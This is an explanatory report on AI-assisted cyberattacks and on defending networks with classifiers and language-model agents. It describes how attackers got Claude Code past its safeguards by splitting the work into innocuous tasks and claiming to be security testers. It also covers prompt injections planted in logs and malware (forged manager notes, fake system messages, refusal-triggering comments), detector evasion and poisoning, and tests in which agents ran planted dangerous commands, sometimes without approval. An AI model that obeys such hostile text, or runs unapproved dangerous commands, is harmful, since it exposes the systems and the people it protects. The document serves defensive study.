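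People chose the targets and gave the work to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They used a framework that split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that looked legitimate on their own. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped the target's systems, found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and reported back. Once a person approved the break-in, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People also approved the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems and made the final decision about what to take.

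Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based partly on the pace of the operation, which peaked at several requests per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. The estimate describes how the labour was split, and a person who does a small share of the labour can still make all the important decisions.

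Claude also made mistakes. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was judging the models of autumn 2025, and models have since become far more reliable at long technical tasks.

The group mostly used ordinary tools that anyone can download, such as network scanners and password crackers, and its own programming mainly connected them to Claude. The new part was how much of the operation an AI could carry out against well-defended organisations. The evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which was describing the misuse of its own product and did not name the victims. Anthropic could see only what the group did through Claude, but it saw that part well and banned the accounts as it found them.

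### The rise in attacks in late 2026

By the following summer, attackers no longer needed a company like Anthropic to provide the model or a state's programmers to build the framework. ARTEX, released in July 2026, is an open-source program that uses language models to test a network's security by attacking it. According to the FBI's alert of 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), criminals were using it by August. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attackers used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and took personal information on about 67,000 people. After compromising a cloud backup service, they tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers.

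ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this isn't a count of attackers, but it shows that withdrawing code does little to stop its use once other people have copies.

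On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It identified ARTEX as the main framework and named five others. The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no capability that was previously out of reach (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks were faster than unaided people, searched more exhaustively, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. Johnson (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the consequences ranged from outages to compromised systems.

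The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's term for AI. It said that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. It listed signs of an agent: very quick decisions, rapid changes to requests that fail, and immediate use of any password it finds. The attacks chain several small configuration errors, each of which an administrator might reasonably have left for later. Attackers also hijack the type of account that programs, including autonomous defenders, use to communicate with one another, because activity from such an account blends into normal business.

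Neither warning shows how common these attacks are. The FBI did not say how many incidents there were or who was responsible. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The trend is clear enough, since three agencies in two countries described the same change within a fortnight.

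The main change since 2025 is in who can attack, and how often. The flaws were old, and a skilled person could have exploited them by hand. But skilled people are expensive and can only work so many hours, so many small organisations with bad security escaped because nobody had bothered to attack them. The clinic can no longer rely on being overlooked. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, made a similar argument in early November, saying that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale.

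The claim that nothing is new may also stop being true. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the test's designers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. This was a test, not a criminal attack, but it suggests that attackers with such models will be able to do more than exploit old mistakes quickly.

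### What an agent hides about its operator

Investigators have long drawn conclusions about attackers from their habits, such as working hours that match a time zone, spelling mistakes or a favourite set of tools. An AI agent can work at any hour, and Lohn expects AI to reduce the clues that human operators leave and perhaps make it easier to frame someone else. A burst of requests at machine speed shows that software is making them, but not whether a spy or an extortionist is using it.

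Tools have also become less useful for identifying attackers. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX, Martin reports, so finding it on a network does little to distinguish them. Other hackers increasingly build new malware for each target, analysts told Johnson, which makes it harder to trace an attack through the malware families that investigators used to track. An older NCSC forecast for the period to 2027 said AI would very probably give more states and non-state groups the means to break into networks. A patient, expert search of a whole network was once fairly good evidence of a state attacker, but now it may come from someone spending a few hours with a rented model.

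Operators also give agents looser instructions. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it which services to try or how to scout the network. Within 90 minutes, the agent found and exploited a flaw that let it insert its own commands into a database query. The victim's logs from that time would have recorded the agent's choices, and they might have looked the same whether the attacker wanted a ransom, a single patient's file or nothing in particular.

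This weakens some familiar clues. A person who goes straight to the clinic's records server probably wants the records, but an agent that searches everything will reach the server whatever its goal. An agent may also do something pointless by mistake, as Claude did when it reported passwords that failed, and an investigator could easily take the resulting mess for a deliberate distraction.

Anthropic later predicted that the techniques an attacker requests from a model will become a weaker sign of how dangerous the attacker is, and that the framework around the model will become a stronger one. This helps model providers, which can sometimes see signs of the framework in their customers' requests, but the clinic can see only what reaches its network.

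Some evidence of motive remains. Lohn points to the servers an attacker uses, intercepted communications and who would benefit, and suggests that a group's customised AI might develop a recognisable style. In the 2025 campaign people still approved the important steps, and ThreatRoundup reports that people still choose the targets in the attacks of late 2026. Defenders may therefore learn most when an agent pauses and then changes course, because a person may have just made a decision. Attackers' goals have probably changed little. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers it unlikely that AI will fundamentally alter what hostile actors want, and highly likely that it will make them faster and more efficient.

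The NCSC also said that good ordinary practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen, which is a reason to worry less about motive. If the clinic fixes the flaw in its booking page, it shuts out both the spy and the extortionist without having to tell them apart. This is a strong argument for spending the clinic's next $10,000 on patching before it buys cleverer software to analyse intruders. However, the NCSC can only describe the attacks it has seen. It said that current frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, but warned that future ones might be stealthier. Stealthy attacks are the most likely to be missing from its sample, and a defender facing one has the greatest need to infer what the intruder wants.

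### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Political scientists use "offence-defence balance" to describe whether the available technology helps attackers more than defenders. Robert Jervis proposed the idea in 1978 to judge how likely states are to fight, since both sides have more reason to strike first when attack is easier. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours defence and nine that it favours attack, then asked how AI would affect each. He also reviewed 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict that Jervis and two co-authors had gathered. He identified 44 likely effects of AI but found no overall advantage for attack or defence, because AI strengthens some arguments on each side and weakens others.

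Two of the arguments seem to contradict each other: attackers must get past every defence, and attackers need only one success. Both are true. Suppose the clinic has three layers of protection and each stops 80 per cent of attacks. A single attack succeeds with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or less than 1 per cent. If 100 independent attacks arrive, the chance that at least one succeeds is

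1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

With 1,000 attacks, at least one is almost certain to succeed. To bring the chance back to 55 per cent, the clinic would need a fourth layer that stops nine attacks in ten. Cheap agents raise the risk by increasing the number of attempts, even if no attempt is cleverer than before. The calculation overstates the risk if many attackers run the same framework and fail at the same point, and understates it if each agent learns from its failures. Lohn adds that every attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice the attacker.

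Defenders have an advantage in what they can see and control. They can record almost anything on their own network, change its layout during an attack, and connect powerful computers to analyse it. An intruder who wants to run a large model has to use the victim's machines or send data out to another computer, and either can raise an alarm. Lohn recognises that this constraint doesn't apply to work done outside the victim's network, such as searching public code for flaws. Defenders can use AI for that search too, and AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists strengthening systems before an attack as one way AI could help them.

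But attackers usually don't care if an attempt fails, because they can start another agent, whereas defenders have to keep the network working. If the clinic's agent installs a bad update on the records server, the on-call doctor can't look up an allergy. Johnson notes that some of the American outages in November appear to have come partly from widespread patching of flaws that AI had found. Martin reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. That seems right for now, though how long attackers keep the advantage depends on how quickly defenders can learn to trust their agents, which is partly an engineering problem.

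The FBI recommends that organisations revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and let people review the decision afterwards, because human approval is too slow against an agent. It also says that any internal system that reads untrusted outside information must be unable to change system settings without human validation, as a guard against prompt injection. A language-model defender that reads an intruder's log entries and then isolates a machine can't follow both recommendations.

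## Detecting attacks with classifiers, and how attackers mislead them

The FBI's advice to isolate affected machines automatically works only if software can identify them. A defender does this with its detector, which both the spy and the extortionist have reason to mislead.

### From events to alerts

A signature detector looks for known signs of an attack, such as a byte sequence from a known ransomware program. It is fast and rarely wrong about what it recognises, but it misses a new program until the vendor supplies a new signature. An anomaly detector learns what is normal for each user or machine and flags anything unusual. It could catch the clinic's 02:13 login without having seen that attack before, though it would also flag a receptionist who came in at five to finish the invoices. A classifier learns from labelled examples and can recognise a new program that resembles old malware.

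In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a classifier of this last type from 3.2 million files. Their software converts each file, without running it, into a list of up to 2,568 numbers called features. These include the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, whether certain revealing strings appear and whether the digital signature looks odd. The classifier combines the features into a score. With the alert threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless files, it caught 94.48 per cent of the malicious ones. A lower threshold would catch more malware but also flag more harmless files.

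Detectors for network traffic work in much the same way. Many use only packet sizes and the delays between packets, so they can classify encrypted traffic without decrypting it.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the clinic's network produces a million events a day, of which 20 belong to an attack. Its detector catches 99 per cent of malicious events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day it produces

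20 × 0.99 = 19.8 true alerts, and

999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts.

The chance that any given alert is real is therefore

19.8 / (19.8 + 1,000) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2 per cent. The detector is wrong about only one harmless event in a thousand, but harmless events outnumber malicious ones by 50,000 to one. People who overlook this imbalance commit the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer security in 2000, using the same proportions for a small office network. He concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits how useful a detector can be. At the clinic, for example, even if the detector caught all 20 malicious events, only about 2 per cent of alerts would be real. To make half the alerts real, the clinic would have to cut false alarms to about one in 50,000 harmless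 events.

Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he used studies of people who run power stations and paper mills. He judged from these that most operators would have lost faith in a system long before 98 per cent of its alarms were false. A technician who ignores the alerts will miss attacks, but the clinic stays open. An autonomous defender that isolated a machine after every alert would do so wrongly about 1,000 times a day, or five times for each of the clinic's 200 machines.

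*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. For example, the clinic's defender could wait for several alerts from one machine before acting. Axelsson assumed that an average intrusion leaves traces in ten records, and ten alerts from desktop 47 within a few minutes would stand out against its usual five false alarms a day. But clusters can have innocent causes too, such as a bad software update that sets off the detector on every desktop at once.

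### Evasion and the limits on what an attacker can change

The calculation so far treats the 99 per cent detection rate as fixed. An attacker can lower it by changing the attack. Let z be a malicious program or a stretch of malicious traffic, φ(z) its list of features, h the detector's scoring function and t the alert threshold. The attacker looks for a change T such that

h(φ(T(z))) < t, while T(z) still does what z did.

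The search is fairly easy with images because the features are roughly the pixels, and an attacker can adjust any pixel without breaking the picture. An attacker who has a copy of the model can use its gradient to find which small adjustments lower the score fastest.

Attackers have less freedom to alter programs and traffic. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, where attacks alter lists of numbers, from the problem space, where attackers have to alter real objects. It identifies four constraints on a real attack. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the program must keep its malicious function, the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive routine processing such as the removal of unused code.

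An attacker usually cannot turn a desired list of features back into a working program. Deleting a network call might lower the score but leave the malware unable to send stolen files. Adding a harmless-looking function also adds the code it depends on, which changes other features and may raise the score again. Attackers face similar limits when changing their network traffic. An intruder who wants to search all the clinic's machines can slow down, but still has to contact each one.

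Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack is possible only if a feature-space attack exists within the same constraints, but a feature-space attack does not guarantee a real one. Success rates measured by altering feature values can therefore be too high, and many studies report only those rates. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) shifts the features of attack traffic towards the average for harmless traffic. It applies some sensible rules, such as keeping packet counts as whole numbers, but acknowledges that an attacker might be unable to produce the resulting traffic. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation. These tests can still help an engineer compare two detectors.

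The constraints make evasion harder but not impossible. Pierazzi and colleagues used a dataset of 170,000 Android apps and automatically transplanted working code from harmless apps into malicious ones. The altered apps evaded a leading classifier and a version of it hardened against such attacks, and each took a few minutes on average to produce. However, the researchers assumed the attacker knew everything about the classifier, and few real attackers do.

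### Evading Gmail's file router and six traffic detectors

Google's own researchers have attacked Gmail's malware detector, which protects a very large number of people. Running every scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify each file's type and send it to a specialised scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika rather than the scanners. In seven common file formats, they changed only bytes that did not affect how a file functioned. Changing 13 bytes was enough to misroute 90 per cent of files.

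With permission from the Gmail team, they also sent a malicious PDF through the live service to their own account. This was a single demonstration, and the PDF had to get past several other checks, so the 90 per cent is the rate for fooling the router rather than for getting malware through Gmail. The attack was also easier than most because Google had published the model it was using in production.

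Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, tested an attacker who knows only whether the detector blocks a given piece of traffic. Their program, NetMasquerade, first learned what ordinary internet traffic looks like. It then used reinforcement learning to adjust the sizes and timing of malicious packets, with a reward for getting past the detector. Its overall success rate was above 96 per cent across six detectors and twelve types of attack. Against one detector, it reached 89 per cent of its final success rate after about 1,000 probes.

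The experiment tested these detectors in a laboratory on replayed attacks, and the detectors used only traffic patterns, not content. It also assumed that a detector drops suspicious packets and lets the sender try again. At the clinic, a defender that isolated desktop 47 after the first detection would remove one of the intruder's footholds, so 1,000 probes from inside the network are unrealistic. An attacker probing from rented machines on the internet does not risk losing a foothold this way.

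Attackers can also learn from automatic responses which attempts the detector caught. An intruder learns almost nothing overnight if a technician reads the alerts in the morning, but gets feedback on every attempt if the defender acts within seconds. Making some of that feedback false would not help the clinic much. When Liu and colleagues made 5 per cent of the feedback wrong, the attack's success rate fell by only about six percentage points.

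### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

Detectors have to keep learning because malware changes. *Trident* (2026) describes the usual method, in which experts label a selection of new samples and engineers retrain the classifier on them. Retraining gives attackers a chance to influence what the detector learns. Axelsson noted that an attacker can teach an anomaly detector to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary.

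Suppose the clinic's detector raises an alarm when a desktop contacts more than twice as many machines in a day as it averaged over the previous week. Desktop 47 normally contacts five a day. An intruder who contacts ten a day for a week raises the average to ten, and can then contact 20 a day in the second week, 40 in the third, 80 in the fourth and 160 in the fifth. In the sixth week the intruder can search the whole network without raising an alarm. Most extortionists would not wait that long, though a spy might.

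Attackers can poison a classifier even if every label in its training data is correct. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) simulates an attacker who adds a fixed pattern to harmless programs and submits them to a service that supplies training data. The classifier learns to associate the pattern with harmless programs, and the attacker then adds it to malware. With 100 such samples inserted into a training set that began with about 22,000 programs, the classifier labelled between 87 and 100 per cent of malware carrying the pattern as harmless.

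That result mainly shows that the classifier was easy to evade, because the same pattern had fooled it 96 to 100 per cent of the time without poisoning. A much weaker pattern left more room for poisoning to help, but even 1,000 inserted samples raised the success rate by at most eight percentage points, and in one case the rate fell.

Yang and colleagues then added a drift detector, which flags programs unlike those in the training data so that a person can examine the most unusual ones. The attacker now had to fool both systems, but large changes that got malware past the classifier could make the drift detector flag it. With some designs, inserting more poisoned samples lowered the attack's success rate, because the drift detector learned to separate programs carrying the pattern from ordinary harmless ones. These experiments took place in the feature space, so nobody has shown that working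 malware would behave the same way.

Other learning systems have proved more fragile. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reviews an earlier experiment on a tool that sorts malware into groups. Poisoning as little as 5 per cent of the data made the tool merge all 40 groups into one.

### Do real attackers bother?

Many security practitioners think researchers worry too much about these attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore not made defences against adversarial machine learning a priority. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in February 2023, they said they had searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients.

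In July 2022, a security company's deep-learning phishing detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a small subset of the rest used tricks that were decades old. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-place teams relied entirely on their knowledge of the field.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to network detectors. Outsiders rarely have access to a deployed model's gradients, and they can try small, blind changes to traffic with almost no effort. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that detectors that keep changing are especially hard to attack.

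This evidence is incomplete, however, because the phishing study examined only pages that left the detector uncertain. It would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely, since the detector would have confidently labelled that page harmless. Incident databases are incomplete too, because a victim who finds malware seldom learns how its author designed it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they write of their central claim, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

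Attackers can also evade detection by trial and error, so whether they compute gradients may be the wrong test. *Trident* cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no product flags them. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that all of the roughly 70 antivirus products on one such service had missed at first. Their classifier scored 0.57 out of 1 on these files, compared with 0.90 on malware from families it had never seen. Rare malware tends to lower this score, but the unseen families were rarer than the missed files, so rarity can't explain the gap. Nobody knows how many of the 6,315 files were written to evade a classifier.

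Simple methods also worked fairly well in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Random changes to timing alone got only 11 to 22 per cent of malicious traffic past the detectors on average, but adding extra packets as well raised that to between 39 and 53 per cent. An attacker who can tolerate a few failures might see no reason to build anything more elaborate.

Nasr and colleagues agree that attackers choose the easiest method, but argue that computing gradients is sometimes the easiest. It was the easiest way to attack Gmail's router, because the alternative was to disguise the malware from a sophisticated scanner. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about cost, which researchers have seldom measured. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences, of which only three gave a cost in dollars and none included human labour.

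Apruzzese and colleagues are probably right about what most attackers had done by 2022, and the NCSC's finding that AI-assisted attackers in late 2026 exploited no new weaknesses fits their view. But expert labour was a large part of the cost of sophisticated evasion, and agents that can program for hours are reducing that cost. The clinic should plan first for an attacker who tries things until one works, like the thief with the trial copy, and revise its estimate for more technical attacks every few months.

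### Defences and their costs

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which engineers create altered attacks, label them correctly and add them to the training data. Nasr and colleagues tried it on Gmail's router. Training against changes of up to ten bytes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to 97 per cent, tripling the errors. Training against 15 bytes reduced it to below 90 per cent. In both cases, attackers who changed more bytes than the training had allowed for almost always succeeded.

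*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained malware classifier let through 28.6 per cent of attacks. The paper's own defence let through 34.4 per cent but was 5.7 times as efficient. *REPLICANT* (2026) found that training on a diverse set of altered malware gave better protection against an unfamiliar attacker but somewhat worse performance at the start. Liu and colleagues recommend training on altered traffic instead of altered features, because a small change to real traffic can change its features a lot. A defence with a mathematical guarantee failed against NetMasquerade because the guarantee covered only small changes in the features.

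Google found that secrecy took fewer resources. It now uses a private version of the router that scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before classifying them, which adds less than a microsecond per file. Even an attacker who had trained 512 imitation models needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time. Scrambling does not stop an attacker who steals the private model or can query it often enough. The clinic could ask its vendor whether trial copies contain the same model that customers run.

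Several sensors can work better than one, but the benefit depends on how the clinic combines them. The table assumes two sensors with independent errors, each with the 99 per cent detection rate and 0.1 per cent false alarm rate used earlier.

| Rule for raising an alert | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real | What the attacker must evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 19.8 | 1,000 | 2% | That sensor |
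| Either of two sensors | 20.0 | 2,000 | 1% | Both sensors |
| Both sensors together | 19.6 | 1 | 95% | Either sensor |

Requiring both sensors to agree almost eliminates false alarms, which makes it attractive for a defender that acts on its alerts. But an attacker can then prevent a response by fooling only one sensor. The clinic could require agreement before isolating a machine, and send the technician the highest-scoring alerts from either sensor.

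The sensors also have to be actually independent. One forgery can fool two detectors that share a log collector, just as one forgery fooled both the defender and the technician in the clinic's test. Two classifiers trained on similar data also share weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues found that ten-byte attacks designed against one version of the router fooled a separately trained version 35 per cent of the time, and that designing them against several versions at once worked much better. Pairing a traffic sensor with one that monitors programs on each desktop is safer than using two traffic classifiers from different vendors.

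Control of the retraining data matters because the same samples can harm or help the classifier. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that adding altered malware with correct labels made evasion less successful. But checking labels takes time. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, people examined 500 of the 6,212 programs that arrived in a month. At ten minutes per program, that would take 83 hours, which a vendor could spare but the clinic's technician could not.

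Testing a retrained detector on known attacks before using it would expose crude poisoning. The test would probably miss a hidden pattern like the one Yang and colleagues used, since the detector behaves normally until the pattern appears. The clinic can also set fixed limits that the detector cannot change as it learns. If no desktop may contact more than 30 others in a day, the intruder who slowly doubled the average on desktop 47 would set off an alarm in the third week. The technician's machine would need an exception, so the clinic would have to watch it more closely.

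## Language models that read logs and malware written by the attacker

A language-model defender reads log entries as text, and the intruder wrote some of that text, so the intruder can use it to influence the model's decisions. This kind of attack doesn't work on a classifier that takes only numbers as input.

### From the attacker's request to the model's input

Suppose an intruder probes the clinic's booking page for a flaw in its database. The web server writes one line to its log for each request. It records the time and the sender's network address, but most of the rest comes from the sender, including the page requested, any username typed into the login box, and the user agent, a field in which a browser identifies itself. The sender can fill that field with English sentences.

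The log collector stores the line like any other. A few minutes later, the defender's software fetches the latest entries and pastes them below the designers' instructions, which might ask the model to label each entry malicious or harmless. The model receives all this as one sequence of text and uses all of it to work out its answer. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending the command and the user's data separately. That fix isn't available for a language model, because it has only one input. Its developers can mark where the data begins and train the model to ignore any orders there, but this only makes it less likely to obey them.

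*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) explains why logs suit this attack better than web pages do. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page has to hope that the victim's model will read the page. With logs, the clinic's software records the intruder's request and delivers it to the model. The intruder needs no password, and the request that attacks the database can also carry the text that hides the attack.

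An agent that examines suspicious files has the same problem, since malware authors choose the names, comments and stored text inside their programs.

### Four kinds of hostile text

In May 2026, Pandey and Bhujang reported testing this attack on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They generated artificial logs of common attacks, added hostile text to one field of each malicious log, and had the model label the logs, summarise them or recommend a response. They tested every combination of four kinds of hostile text, three tasks and four levels of defence, which made 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious and 80 harmless logs.

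Blunt orders to ignore the instructions mostly failed, as did orders disguised as encoded data. The model labelled no malicious logs harmless in response to either, which shows that it could recognise the underlying attacks. Forged authority worked much better. When the text imitated a note from a security manager, the model labelled 68 per cent of malicious logs harmless under the simplest prompt. False structure, which imitated the end of the log and the start of a verdict, corrupted 96 per cent of summaries. These summaries typically left out the attack, played it down or said no action was needed. Checking only for a false "harmless" label would have missed nearly all of them.

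The simplest defence labelled each field and warned the model not to trust the field's contents. Pandey and Bhujang then added either a filter that removed suspicious keywords or a rule that restricted the answer to a fixed form, such as one of three labels.

| Defence | Average success of all attacks | Best attack on labels | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
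| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Labelled fields and a warning | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Labelled fields and a keyword filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Labelled fields and fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The average makes the defences look better than they are because it includes two kinds of text that mostly failed, which a sensible attacker would avoid. An attacker who picked the best text for each task would still succeed 20 to 38 per cent of the time against fixed answers, the defence with the lowest average. Fixed answers keep the attacker's words out of the report, but the model reads the forged note before it picks a label, so the note can still influence its choice.

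The exact percentages probably don't carry over to other models. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator based on earlier research. It predicted that blunt orders would hide 92 per cent of malicious logs from an undefended model, but the real figure was zero.

### Agents that can run commands

An agent with access to the clinic's machines can do the damage itself, rather than just mislead the technician with a false summary. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models that April as agents for diagnosing faults in cloud systems. Shah planted 32 hostile instructions, some disguised as routine repair steps, in realistic logs and error reports, and tested each instruction five times on each model. The test software intercepted the agents' commands, so none took effect. The table gives the results for five of the models when Shah told them they could investigate and fix problems.

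| Model | Issued the planted command exactly | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after reading harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 0% |

The other three models issued the planted command in between 12 and 33 per cent of trials.

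Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often after reading harmless logs as after reading hostile ones, so its 16 per cent rate may partly reflect a general tendency to attempt fixes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued them only after reading hostile logs, so the hostile text probably influenced it, even though it never copied a planted command and flagged the injection in 72 per cent of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one planted command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data, but issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

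When Shah told the agents to report their findings without fixing anything, every model except Llama issued the planted command in at most 2 per cent of trials, while Llama still issued it in 30 per cent. This instruction would suit an agent that only advises the technician, but not an autonomous defender, which has to act on its findings.

Commercial filters that scan a model's input for injections caught almost none of the 32 instructions. Microsoft's caught one, Google's caught none, and Amazon's did not inspect text returned by an agent's tools. An open-source filter caught one and raised a false alarm on a harmless log. The filters recognised the same instructions when Shah removed the surrounding log format, so the timestamps and error messages had apparently hidden them. Shah wrote all the instructions. The agents also had broad powers, and a more restricted product might do better.

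### Messages to AI tools in real malware

Malware authors have begun to include text meant for the AI models that examine their programs. In 2025 Check Point Research described an early example, a prototype that looked half finished and contained an order aimed at AI tools. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), who study a subtler attack in *ALIBI*, note that the attempt failed because the AI recognised the order and refused to follow it.

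Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, collected 84 samples from four families of malware containing text meant to mislead AI tools between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, gives an intruder remote control of a computer, but it opens with a comment meant to convince AI tools that the script only generates prime numbers. At least four attackers copied the comment word for word into nine unrelated scripts. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) reports that the best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of test runs. The tests show that such text can work, but not that it has got malware past any organisation's defences.

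Other malware is designed to make the model abandon its analysis. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac backdoor containing 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks and lack of memory. The messages imitate the template that an AI analysis tool might use, apparently to mislead the model into treating its session as failing. SentinelLABS linked the backdoor to North Korea with high confidence. No conventional scanner on the VirusTotal service detected it in late June, but this is not evidence that the fake messages work, because they target language models rather than scanners.

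The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 included a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon in a script it used against a target in Ukraine. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), the comment was meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. ESET also describes a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times to fill the limited amount of text a model can read at once. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that public reports name no model or product that GuardBreaker defeated.

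The wording of these messages suggests what their writers expected. Gaslight's author expected a tool that pastes a file's contents into a template, and tried to guess the template's format. GuardBreaker makes sense only if some scanners let a file through when the model declines to answer. UAC-0099 also checks whether analysts' tools are running on a machine, so the comment fits its habit of preparing for inspection. However, adding a comment takes almost no effort, and the people who copied FRUITSHELL's may never have encountered an AI scanner. The copying also makes the comment poor evidence of who wrote a script.

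Fetterman argues that hostile text is always detectable because it has to be in plain language for the model to read it. That is a good reason to search for text addressed to AI tools, which legitimate software rarely contains, but the search can miss hostile text written to look like ordinary documentation.

### Cover stories and newer models

Choi and colleagues tried this with Windows malware. They added text to each file that presented the file as part of a genuine security product and explained its suspicious abilities, without changing the code that runs. This explanation is plausible because security products also monitor other programs and resist being switched off. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of the 50 original files as malicious. With the added text, it classified 30 of those 35 as harmless. Direct orders to the model, used instead of the explanation, changed none of the 35 verdicts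 to harmless.

Newer models did better. GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of the 35 files as less than malicious and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 15 that way, but neither called any file harmless. The cover story may not explain all of these lower ratings. Choi and colleagues selected the files using Gemini's original verdicts, so GPT-5.5 Pro might have rated some of them merely suspicious anyway. A lower rating would still help an intruder at the clinic if the defender isolated machines only when it rated a file malicious.

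The story also works better when it fits the file. Choi and colleagues repeated the test on 40 pieces of Linux malware, most of which resembled programs for hijacking small internet-connected devices and so looked less like security software. Gemini called 16 of them harmless, while GPT-5.5 Pro rated one as less than malicious and Opus 4.7 rated three that way.

Newer models can still fail badly when they can act. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published an attack it calls Friendly Fire. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf hid a malicious program in a software library and wrote documentation recommending a security check that launched it. They asked two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to test the library's security. Both agents ran the malicious program without asking for approval. Milanov and Khlaaf had designed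 the attack around Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the same files worked on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 sometimes detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway.

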